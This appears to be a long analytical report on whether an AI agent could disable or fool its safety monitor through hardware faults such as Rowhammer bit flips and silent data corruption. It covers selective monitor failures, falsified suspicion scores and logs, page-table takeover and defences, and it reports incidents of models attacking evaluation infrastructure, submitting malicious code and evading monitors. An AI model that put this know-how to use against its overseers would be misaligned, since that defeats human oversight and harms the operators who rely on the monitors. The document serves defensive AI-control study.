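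A broken monitor can also return an ordinary-looking score every time, much as the classifiers in GPUBreach returned ordinary category names. The operator would then have to notice a change in the pattern of scores. Suppose the monitor normally flags 2% of log entries, mostly false alarms. A healthy monitor would have only about a 1% chance (0.98²³⁰) of flagging none of 230 consecutive entries, so a run that long would suggest a fault. A busy agent might produce that many entries in an hour. Feeding the monitor a few known bad commands would reveal the failure sooner.

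A monitor that fails only on chosen cases is the most dangerous kind, because ordinary tests would not reveal the failure. Researchers have caused this kind of failure in image classifiers by flipping a single bit. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) made classifiers give a wrong answer on images containing a particular trigger. The attack worked 99.6% of the time on average and lowered accuracy on normal images by only 0.06%. An operator who tested such a classifier on 1,000 normal images would expect less than one extra mistake. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) got similar results with classifiers that use low-precision integer weights.

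*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used bit flips to change three language models' answers to two questions, the name of the first US president and the highest mountain in the world. This took between 3 and 14 flips, and the altered models still solved 65% to 85% of a set of school maths problems. The researchers induced flips with Rowhammer in the main memory of an old desktop computer, not in a GPU. On one model, plausible wrong answers such as another president's name took 4 flips, while invented names took 32 and did more damage to the model's other abilities. Changing a monitor's score from 0.9 to 0.1 might therefore take fairly few flips, since monitors often give both scores.

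However, the commands a monitor reads vary far more than a fixed question about presidents. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what evasion would require. The researchers altered six language models used as shopping agents so that a trigger word in the customer's request made the agent recommend a chosen brand. The attack worked 93% to 99% of the time, and the agents scored 90% to 100% on requests without the trigger. A monitor with a comparable flaw could ignore any command containing a certain word and score all other commands correctly.

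None of these studies attacked a monitor that was watching an agent, and in both language-model studies the attacker knew every weight. If the monitor is a publicly available model, an agent may be able to download an identical copy and study it. But if its developer has trained the monitor further and kept the result private, the critical bits may be different ones. The agent would also need the bits it wants to flip to be stored in weak memory cells. *TFL* also cites research in which a few flips weakened a language model's trained safety behaviour.

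I think this evidence makes a selective failure credible for an attacker who already has precise control over the monitor's memory. Scattered flips should far more often have no effect or cause a crash, and the next most likely result is nonsense output.

### What a flip can do to a log

A single flipped bit can change the meaning of a log entry. Computers store the character "9" as 00111001 and "1" as 00110001, which differ in one bit. A logged suspicion score of 0.9 could therefore become 0.1, and anyone reading the log would see nothing odd.

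The effect of a flipped bit on a log entry depends on where the entry is when the bit flips. If the computer hasn't yet saved the entry to disk, the saved record will be wrong. After saving it, the computer often keeps a copy of the file in memory to speed up reading, and a flip there may affect only that copy. People reading the log on the same machine would see the false entry until the computer discarded the copy, while the disk still held the correct entry. But if a program later added a line to the same block of the file, the computer could write the whole block back to disk, including the wrong bit.

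A hash chain can expose changes like these. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Each new fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 30 and 45 produce the fingerprints 12, 17 and 67. If a bit flip changes the second entry from 30 to 31, recalculating the chain gives 12, 18 and 74, so the second and third fingerprints no longer match the stored ones. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, typically 256 bits, which makes finding a different entry with the same fingerprint impractical.

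The chain of fingerprints works well against random faults, but it has two important gaps. It cannot detect an error that occurs before the program calculates the fingerprint. If the score has already changed from 0.9 to 0.1 in memory, the chain will preserve the false score. It also cannot detect tampering by an agent that can rewrite the whole log, because the agent can change an entry and then recalculate every later fingerprint so that the chain is still consistent.

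Storing the latest fingerprint on another machine closes the second gap, because the agent's recalculated chain would end in a different fingerprint. A complete remote copy also preserves the original entries. Sending each entry as soon as it is created limits how much a crash can erase. Programs often collect log entries in memory before saving them, so a server that crashes may lose its last few seconds of records, which may include the agent causing the crash. Numbering the entries at least makes the loss detectable.

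Remote copies don't help if a log entry was wrong before it left the server. To catch that error, the company would need a second record of the same event from another source, such as a network device that logs the agent's connections independently. None of the neural-network studies included an attack on a log, so this part of the argument is based on how logs work, not experiments.

### Why a page-table entry matters more than a weight

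A neural network spreads each decision over many weights, so most errors have little effect. The small language model in *Rotated Robustness* usually kept working with some 200,000 wrong bits. Page tables have no such redundancy. In GPUBreach, some entries covered 2 MB of memory, enough for about a million 16-bit weights. If a wrong entry pointed to part of a monitor, an agent could rewrite all of the weights there without flipping another bit. If it pointed to a page table, the agent could give itself access to everything else on the card.

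Random faults rarely hit a page table, because page tables are small. An entry for a 2 MB page takes up 16 bytes on the GPUs that Lin and colleagues studied, so about 390 KB of entries would cover all 48 GB of an A6000. About one random flip in 130,000 would land there. A card running several programs or using smaller pages would have larger tables, but they would still take up a tiny part of memory. Lin and colleagues instead arranged for a page table to be where they already knew a cell was weak.

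Most errors in a page table would also fail to break the sandbox. An altered entry may point to a page that contains nothing useful, or to an address that does not exist, in which case the hardware reports an error and stops the program. Lin and colleagues expected their first corrupted entry to lead to an invalid page or another user's data, and needed further attempts to reach something they could exploit.

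A successful change, however, raises no error, because the agent's writes comply with the altered table. An operator might find the problem by comparing the table with a trusted record of which program owns which memory. In GPUBreach, the takeover of the host left one conspicuous sign: the GPU stopped working properly and needed a reset. But the host's operating system remained stable, and by then the attacker had full administrative control and could have edited any log on that machine.

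### Damage to the agent itself

An AI system that shares hardware with its monitor may damage itself first. If the agent's weights take up 32 GB of a GPU's memory and the monitor's take up 8 GB, a random flip among the weights is four times as likely to hit the agent's. A corrupted mathematics library could ruin both models if they use the same copy. The GPU reset that followed the GPUBreach takeover would have interrupted every model on the GPU.

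A damaged agent would not necessarily stop. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault and kept answering. An agent with a similar fault might pursue its plan badly, abandon it or do something that neither people nor the agent had intended. An attempted evasion could then fail, but the company's earlier safety tests of the agent might also no longer apply.

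An agent whose model runs on a different machine avoids most of this risk and can keep trying. Each failed attempt may still crash the monitor or leave an error in the system's records.

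## Records of faults and attacks in working systems

Large computer systems record many accidental faults. Since 2024, operators of AI clusters have published enough of these records to show how often hardware fails without an attacker. There are far fewer records of deliberate faults. Researchers have induced many such faults in laboratories, but as of September 2025 there was no known Rowhammer attack outside research.

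### How often accelerators fail

Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs and reported the interruptions to training in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of them. Faults in the GPUs and the links between them accounted for 30.1% of all interruptions, and faults in HBM3 memory for another 17.2%.

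Those 72 memory faults occurred over about 21 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). That is one fault per 295,000 GPU-hours, or one every 30-plus years for a single GPU. Large clusters fail often mainly because they have so many parts. At Meta's overall rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes, which matches an estimate quoted in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster.

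Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in a supercomputer at the University of Illinois over 11.7 million GPU-hours, up to March 2025. They searched the system logs for serious error codes from NVIDIA's driver and counted rapid repeats of the same error as one error. On average, a machine with A100s had a serious error every 154 hours, and one with H100s every 292 hours.

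Detected uncorrectable errors in memory were much rarer. The A100s had one per 283,000 GPU-hours and the H100s one per 89,000. Much of that difference comes from the H100s' larger memory, 96 GB against 40 GB. The H100 rate implies only about 24 errors in five months, so a longer study could change it considerably.

These logs left out single-bit flips that ECC had corrected. An operator with no other records would miss a rise in corrected flips, which might reveal an attacker searching for weak memory cells.

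Percentages of failures are harder to compare than rates. *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces a ByteDance table in which ECC errors make up 38.9% of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. But in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPU memory errors make up only 0.3% of about 55,000 incidents from three months of training jobs. Those incidents include full disks, overloaded CPUs and planned code changes, as well as a broad category of GPU software errors (36.1% of the total) that may include some memory faults.

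### Errors that no check reports

Logs cannot show how often silent data corruption happens. Two papers from 2021, Google's *Cores that don't count* and Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, drew attention to the problem in large fleets of servers. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that defects in individual chips can cause errors at certain temperatures or levels of use.

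Google has since published defect rates in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that 5,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. The true figures are probably higher because the tests used to measure them miss some defective chips.

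Google's engineers measured how often defective accelerators produce wrong outputs by adding checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of the running time. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every six and a half weeks. A cluster the size of Meta's would have about 16 defective accelerators, which at that rate would together produce a wrong output about every three days.

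Reported events are somewhat rarer, as expected if many wrong outputs have no visible effect. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated that one event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

Ma and colleagues studied how silent data corruption affects a language model, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of it. They paired each with a healthy machine, ran the same training on both and compared the results number by number. Three of the 15 made no errors in the first test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from one part of the network were wrong, while on several others the share was below one in a billion. Errors tended to come in bursts, with long gaps between them.

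The damage was usually small. In a test of single training steps, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust the weights. When the team gave trained models further training (fine-tuning), most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. On a few, however, errors caused sudden jumps in the model's error score, and in some cases ruined the weights completely.

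Some of these faults are arguably induced, because they depend on what the software is doing. The two worst machines made the most errors in the first few steps of a run, probably because starting up put more load on the system. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy training workloads can activate defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. A program's activity alone might therefore make a defective accelerator miscalculate, though the experiments on voltage and power did not achieve this with a sound GPU. To exploit this, an agent would need to share one of these rare chips with its monitor, and would still have no obvious way to choose which calculation went wrong.

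### Monitors already run on imperfect hardware

Suppose the company in the opening example grows and runs its monitors on 1,000 accelerators. At Google's rate, about one of them silently corrupts data. If that chip scores one log entry per second and makes errors at the median rate, it produces one wrong output for every 4 million entries. Any realistic monitor misjudges entries far more often than that even on fault-free hardware, so random silent corruption should add very little to its error rate. However, a chip like those in Ma and colleagues' worst machine could affect a large share of the monitor's scores.

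Outages probably matter more. In the Illinois study, machines with A100s were available 99.4% of the time, or about nine minutes of downtime a day. One GPU error put a machine out of service for 23 hours. If a company lets its agent keep working while the monitor is down, the agent will get unsupervised time without attacking anything, and would only have to wait for an outage and notice it.

### Telling a deliberate fault from an ordinary one

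At the rate Cui and colleagues found for H100s, a fleet of 1,000 GPUs would have about 99 detected uncorrectable memory errors each year. A single extra error caused by an agent would be hard to pick out. A sustained attack would be much easier to notice, though an operator might at first mistake the errors for signs of a failing card. GPUThor reports causing about one such error per hour on a workstation card with ECC on, nearly 90,000 times the ordinary rate for a single H100.

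The symptoms rarely identify the cause. In one month of large training jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced 62 crashes from invalid memory accesses. Users' code caused 41 of them, and faulty hardware or supporting software caused the other 21. In another case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible for a silent GPU fault, because the error did not recur reliably.

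Checking for absurd values wouldn't catch much silent data corruption. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and only about 1% of the resulting silent corruptions were infinite or "not a number". Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so experiments that inject single flips model defective chips poorly. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that silent corruption can look like harmless numerical noise. They detect suspicious training updates and recompute them, which can repair the damage without establishing its cause.

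Operators also have good reasons not to investigate. ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines when it cannot quickly identify the faulty one, because a precise diagnosis would leave many GPUs idle. Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, who find nothing wrong with 36% of those. Replacing a machine and restarting from a clean copy would probably undo an attack on a monitor's weights, but it could also destroy the evidence, and the attacker might then try again elsewhere.

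During testing of the Illinois system, one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was watching for errors that required a GPU reset.

### How many ordinary computers have vulnerable memory

Rowhammer researchers have usually tested a few dozen memory modules or fewer, and have found between 18% and 100% of them vulnerable. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, instead asked volunteers to test their own computers. At conferences and universities, they handed out thousands of USB sticks containing software that automatically ran up to seven published Rowhammer tools. Between 30 December 2024 and 30 June 2025, they received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped on 93 computers, or 11.3%.

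The results varied widely by type of memory. The table counts sets of results, and some volunteers tested the same computer more than once:

| Memory | Sets of results | With bit flips | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 | 27.2% |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 | 8.8% |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 | 0% |
| Other or unidentified | 119 | 0 | 0% |

The true share of computers with vulnerable memory is probably higher than the tests found. Most of the tools need the mapping from memory addresses to physical rows, and the software worked this out in only 453 of the 1,006 cases. Longer tests also found flips more often. Flips appeared in 4.7% of three-hour tests, 10.6% of eight-hour tests and 30.7% of 60-hour tests, although the longest tests included many similar machines in one university's computer rooms.

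The zero result for DDR5 is especially weak evidence of safety, because the researchers did not include the only tool then known to flip bits in it. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) describes a later attack that flipped bits in all 15 of the DDR5 chips tested. The attack gained root access on an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds.

Vulnerable memory does not guarantee a successful attack. The tools that worked well on DDR4 relied on a memory configuration that normally requires administrator rights to set up. The study did not test GPU memory, and its volunteers were mostly students, security researchers and other technical users.

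An AI agent's chance of finding a vulnerable machine depends as much on how many machines it can reach as on the average vulnerability rate. If each machine has a 12.5% chance of being vulnerable, the share of all results with flips, an agent confined to one machine will usually have no vulnerable machine to attack. An agent that can run code on ten unrelated machines has a 74% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.875¹⁰). Servers that a company buys together may use the same type of memory, in which case nearly all or nearly none of them are vulnerable.

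### No known attack outside research

In September 2025, 11 years after the first paper on Rowhammer, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues presented *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, a review of 32 papers on such attacks. They knew of no Rowhammer attack outside academia. They also criticised the research for using small samples and unrealistic scenarios, and for assuming attackers have more access than real ones would.

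In 2022, an engineer writing online as anonymousaisafety used the same kind of record to argue that people greatly exaggerate the threat. The debate was about whether anyone could build a computer that even a superhuman AI could not hack. The engineer pointed out that eight years of research had produced dozens of demonstrations and no known attack in the wild, and explained this by the narrow conditions an attack requires:

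- The target has to run the attacker's code. Web browsers and rented cloud servers do this, but a device with fixed software in read-only memory does not.
- The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, which bits to flip and, if the memory has ECC, which code it uses.
- The attack needs minutes to days without interruption.
- The target must not find and repair flipped bits quickly, which is feasible mainly on devices with little memory.
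- The target must not consist of separate computers that compare results and vote, because the attacker would have to cause the same error on several of them at once.
- The target must not crash, which the engineer considered by far the most likely outcome.

An attacker who could flip bits through network traffic alone would not need to run code on the target. But an engineer noted that attackers using one such method could not choose where the flips occurred, and that limiting the traffic rate would stop the attack.

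The condition about running code offers little protection against AI agents, because companies deploy many of them to write and run code. The engineer accepted that a system that runs other people's programs will eventually be compromised, and advised against building such systems. By that reasoning, letting an agent share a machine with its monitor is already a design mistake.

Some of the other conditions have also become easier to meet. An agent that can run commands can often look up which hardware and software it is using. The argument predates the GPU attacks of 2025 and 2026. GPUThor took about a minute with ECC off, but with ECC on it first needed a four-day search, so the point about uninterrupted time still partly holds.

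The arguments about crashes and voting have held up better. Crashes from detected errors far outnumbered silent corruptions in the GPUThor tests with ECC on. Nobody has shown a Rowhammer attack that causes matching errors on several separate machines. Voting would still fail if the agent could reach the program that counts the votes.

The lack of known Rowhammer attacks is weak evidence that the method is impractical, because criminals have easier ones. The engineer made this point too, noting that attackers still leave infected USB drives for people to find or trick them into downloading malware. If easier methods explain the record, it is little guide to whether Rowhammer would work for an attacker who needed it, as an agent in a well-built sandbox might. Suppose a person first gave even odds that Rowhammer was practical, and thought that a practical method had a 60% chance of going unused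 or unnoticed for eight years. The clean record should then lower their estimate only from 50% to 37.5% (0.6/1.6).

Some attacks may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. A flipped bit doesn't show which program caused it, and operators often replace faulty hardware without diagnosing the fault. Still, an attacker normally has to put a program on the victim's machine, and investigators who recovered it could work out what it did. A few attacks could have gone undetected, but widespread criminal use would probably have come to light by now.

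Another participant in the 2022 debate replied that a monitor for rogue AI could not be as simple and closed as the engineer's secure devices, because it would have to process complicated input from an untrusted system and its developers would need to keep updating it. The engineer agreed that hostile input might compromise the machines that read it, but pointed out that a monitor can also miss a rogue AI without anyone hacking it. An agent does not need to flip any bits if it can phrase a harmful command so that the monitor scores it as safe.

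## What search algorithms and AI models have done with hardware

An AI system trying to induce a hardware fault would have to find or adapt a method without a human expert doing the work. In two well-known experiments, simple search algorithms exploited physical effects that the experimenters had not expected. Current AI models are far more capable than those algorithms and can already break into well-protected software, but there appears to be no public report of one inducing a hardware fault or trying to.

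### A circuit that relied on unconnected parts

Both experiments used a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a set of random designs, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores those, and repeats. This process doesn't require a theory of why a design works.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used this method to configure an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The circuit had to distinguish 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones using 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock and no outside components. The task was hard because one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long as a signal takes to cross a cell. In each generation, a PC loaded 50 candidate designs onto the real chip one at a time, played each one ten half-second tones, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two pitches.

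None of the first 50 designs could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best one did it without visible errors. Thompson then held cells at a constant 0 or 1 to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit less reliable, and in one case ruined it. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Voltage attacks on FPGAs also work through shared power wiring, and Rowhammer depends partly on electromagnetic coupling.

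The design's performance depended on the temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C or open windows cooled it to 23.5 °C. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

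Newer chips behave in much the same way. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes repeating the tone experiment successfully. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a set rate, then loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C greatly increased the frequency, then stopped the pulses until the chip cooled.

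### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the 25 kHz target.

Some of the other circuits also scored well but turned out not to oscillate steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, although neither radio reception nor the PCs were a planned part of the experiment. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were stable enough over the two milliseconds of each test to earn a good score.

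Even some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation did not oscillate at all, even though it included the stray electrical effects the researchers expected, so reviewing the design on paper would probably have missed whatever made the circuits work.

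These results are good evidence for the unlisted-channel argument, which holds that a list of a system's physical effects is always incomplete. They are weaker evidence that an AI system could evade a monitor, because neither experiment corrupted another program's data. Both experiments also gave the algorithm direct control of the circuit's wiring, whereas an AI model on a GPU runs on wiring that the manufacturer has fixed.

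### How much feedback the search needed

Thompson's algorithm ran for 5,000 generations of 50 designs, or 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, the tests alone took about two weeks, and all ran on the same physical chip.

The measurements also had to reward partial progress. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. In the oscillator experiment, Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. The radios got their scores from this reward.

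A blind search for ways to cause Rowhammer bit flips would get very little feedback on partial progress. A memory cell that has lost a third of its charge normally reads the same as a full one, and the next refresh restores the charge, so the search would detect no change until a bit flipped. Human researchers overcame this by reasoning about how memory works, and an AI model would probably have to do the same.

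Reinforcement learning is the part of AI training that most resembles these experiments. The model attempts many tasks, and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It could therefore reinforce a hardware fault that happened to raise a score, even if nobody intended it to. But the effect would have to be large enough to stand out. If scores normally vary by σ and a behaviour raises the average by δ, the number of attempts needed to notice the difference is roughly

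*n* ≈ (σ/δ)².

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A trick that raises the average by 0.1 becomes detectable after about 25 attempts. A behaviour that causes a helpful fault once in a million attempts raises the average by at most 0.000001, so detecting it would take about 250 billion attempts. An otherwise impossible task is an exception, because every honest attempt scores zero and a single success stands out. Even then, training would reinforce everything the model did in that attempt, most of it unrelated to the fault.

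Large training runs also spread attempts over many machines whose weak memory cells are in different places. A behavior that works on only one card in 10,000 would not be rewarded on the others. Training could more easily reward a general skill, such as writing a program that tests whatever machine it runs on, and a model can learn that kind of skill from ordinary programming tasks.

A deployed model's weights normally stay the same, so it does not evolve as Thompson's circuit did. An agent that runs code can still experiment within a single task, because it sees the output, errors and timing of each program and can try again. A model that only exchanges text with a user gets no measurements of the hardware unless someone supplies them.

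### What inference alone can reach

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can disturb memory through inference alone, so the answer here is based on how inference software works.

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, a conventional model reads all of its weights in an order that the software determines, whatever the text says. Three kinds of memory access do depend on the text:

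- An embedding lookup turns each token into a list of numbers by reading one entry of a large table. The token determines which entry the GPU reads.
- Some models divide many of their weights into groups called experts. At each layer, a small network chooses which experts will process the token, so the text affects which weights the GPU reads.
- The model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache and reads them again for each new one. A longer conversation means more reading, and some models read only the parts that seem relevant. The serving software decides where in memory the results go.

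A model could in principle influence all three by choosing its words, but it would have to activate particular rows very quickly. GPUThor's weakest GDDR6 cells needed about 12,300 activations of neighbouring rows within a refresh cycle, which takes about 22 milliseconds on an A6000. The number of activations that inference produces in one cycle is

tokens per second × 0.022 × activations per token.

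Suppose the GPU reads a row once per token, in pieces of 32 bytes, and other traffic closes the row after every piece. A two-kilobyte row then needs 64 activations, which is close to the worst case for a single pass. At 50 tokens per second, that is about 70 activations per cycle. At 1,000 tokens per second, which only a small model could reach on such a card, it is about 1,400, and the number needed is still nearly nine times higher. The GPU usually caches the data it uses many times per token, so most of the repeated reads never reach the memory rows, and repeating a word would have the same problem.

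Batching, in which servers process many users' requests together to save time, reduces the model's influence further. Suppose a layer has 256 experts, each token uses eight, and a batch contains 256 tokens from different users. If the choices are independent and evenly spread, the chance that a given expert goes unused is (1 − 8/256)²⁵⁶, or about 0.03%. The GPU would therefore read almost every expert at every step, whatever any one conversation contained. Without batching, the model would have more influence over which experts the GPU reads, but not over how often it reads each row.

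The same reasoning applies to power. Changing the numbers in a calculation can change an A100's power draw by as much as 67%, but that figure comes from changing whole matrices. In a batch of 256 requests, all requests share the same model weights, and each supplies less than half a percent of the numbers that vary. If 160 watts of the power draw depended proportionally on those numbers, one request could change it by about 0.6 watts.

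A flaw in the serving software could make these estimates wrong. For example, a badly written GPU function might reread one memory row thousands of times when it received unusual text. A model would still have to discover the flaw without measuring memory, and then get a useful bit to flip. A model therefore seems very unlikely to cause a targeted fault through inference alone, at least with well-tested software.

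### Models that write and run code

For an agent that can run programs, the main question is skill, and AI models are now very skilled at attacking software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to root access. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that it can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

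Other companies' models have similar skills. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased models found a flaw in code that most servers run before their operating system starts. Security audits and automated testing had missed the flaw since 2008. An attacker could use it to take control of a machine before the usual startup checks could stop the attack.

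That is about as close to the hardware as a software bug gets, but a patch can still fix it. ExploitGym, a large test of AI models' ability to exploit known flaws, also covers only software bugs. According to Anthropic, its 898 flaws come from open-source projects, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. None of these results measures whether a model can write a GPU program that controls memory precisely enough to flip a chosen bit.

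The nearest evidence comes from side channels, which leak data without changing it. Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to write working versions of known side-channel attacks on processors. Like fault attacks, these depend on physical details that differ between chips and do not appear in a program's code. The team gave one model, Qwen3-Coder, different kinds of help with the same attack:

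| Help given to the model | Successes in ten runs |
| --- | --- |
| one agent with tools for measuring the hardware | 0 |
| the same, plus reference notes on the attack | 5 |
| two agents with notes but without the measuring tools | 1 |
| two agents with notes and the measuring tools | 7 |

The lone agent made errors in the attack code and often blamed its failures on the processor's defences or random noise. Ten runs is a small sample, and an agent with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in 20. The drop from seven successes to one when the measuring tools were removed is more informative. Like Thompson's algorithm, the models did much better when they could measure the actual chip.

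With full support, the best combination of model and attack succeeded every time. Dipta and colleagues report one working program that cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. But they had prepared the reference notes using working examples of the attacks, so the models were reproducing known methods. Today's strongest models would probably need less help, though the team did not test them.

A fault attack would also be harder to practise, because a failed attempt may crash the GPU the agent is using, while a failed side-channel attempt usually just returns the wrong data. But an agent could start from the published code for the GPU attacks, and current models are good at adapting existing code to a slightly different machine. The best models could probably reproduce a published Rowhammer attack if somebody gave them the hardware and permission to try. Discovering a new physical effect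 would be much harder, and there is no evidence yet that a model can do it.

### Whether a model would try

Two incidents from July 2026 are relevant to whether a model would attack something without being asked. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR concluded in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute described in October, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Neither incident was reported to involve hardware faults.

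OpenAI then tested whether models given a very hard task would attack the systems around the evaluation instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never attempted one.

The result for Astra is encouraging, but rare behaviour is hard to rule out by testing. A model that attacked in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 tests without attacking. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the recent incidents.

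In all of these cases, the models had a software route available. The cases suggest that some models will attack nearby infrastructure to get a better result, and a model would need that kind of motive to evade a monitor. They provide little evidence about whether a model would choose a hardware fault, because such a fault is not known to have been useful in any of them.

### Why software comes first, and when it might not

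An agent that wanted to disable its monitor would have good reasons to look for a software bug first. It can study source code on a separate machine and test an attack on a copy, without touching the monitor. A good exploit works on every machine with the same software, while a Rowhammer attack depends on where each machine's weak memory cells are. Failed attempts to flip bits can also crash the server or leave errors in its records.

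The earlier formula for repeated attempts, *p*/(*p* + *q*), shows how the choice between software and hardware might change. If each software attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding undetected and a 1% chance of raising an alarm that stops the agent, the agent has a 50% chance of eventually succeeding. If each hardware attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the same 1% chance of an alarm, the agent's chance of eventual success is only about 9%. But if better security cuts the success rate of each software attempt to 0.01%, the chance of eventual success through software falls to about 1%, and hardware becomes the better option.

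Defenders are already using AI to make that kind of improvement. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reported in November that an OpenAI model had found and fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in the Linux kernel. How far this closes the software route depends on how many flaws remain, which can be roughly estimated from the overlap between independent searches. If two searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, the total is about *ab*/*c*. If two models each find 1,000 flaws and 900 are the same, the total is about 1,111, and about 11 remain unfound. If only 100 are the same, the total is about 10,000, and about 8,100 remain unfound. However, similar models tend to find similar flaws, so a large overlap can make software look safer than it is. Google's AI also independently found the 18-year-old firmware flaw, but a single shared discovery provides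 very little information about the total.

A formally verified sandbox could rule out software attacks much more abruptly. If a proof like seL4's covers all the code that separates the agent from its monitor, the agent can't find the bugs the proof excludes by searching that code. It would have to attack one of the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

Software fixes also arrive faster than new memory chips. Faisal reports that repairs for the firmware flaw will take months, but a company may keep a workstation GPU for years. On a card with GDDR6 memory and ECC off, GPUThor works in about a minute and doesn't require finding a new flaw. For an agent that already has permission to run GPU code on such a card, this might be easier than finding an unknown bug in a well-maintained operating system. The argument that an agent would attack software first may therefore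 already be wrong for some machines.

The argument also concerns what a typical agent would try first, but a company may run many agents. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of trying a hardware attack, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%.

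## Tests and designs of protective measures

An agent can evade its monitor through a hardware fault only if all five conditions hold at once, so a company needs to reliably prevent only one of them. This is difficult on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, where researchers have now bypassed both ECC and the IOMMU. A company with such cards will probably need several measures that target different conditions.

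### Keeping agents off vulnerable memory

The most direct way to deny an agent suitable hardware is to stop it from running its own GPU code on that hardware. All five published GPU attacks required the ability to run such code, and the GPUThor researchers advise restricting untrusted GPU programs, as The Hacker News reported. This restriction would not affect an agent that repairs websites, but it might prevent an agent that does machine-learning research from doing much of its job.

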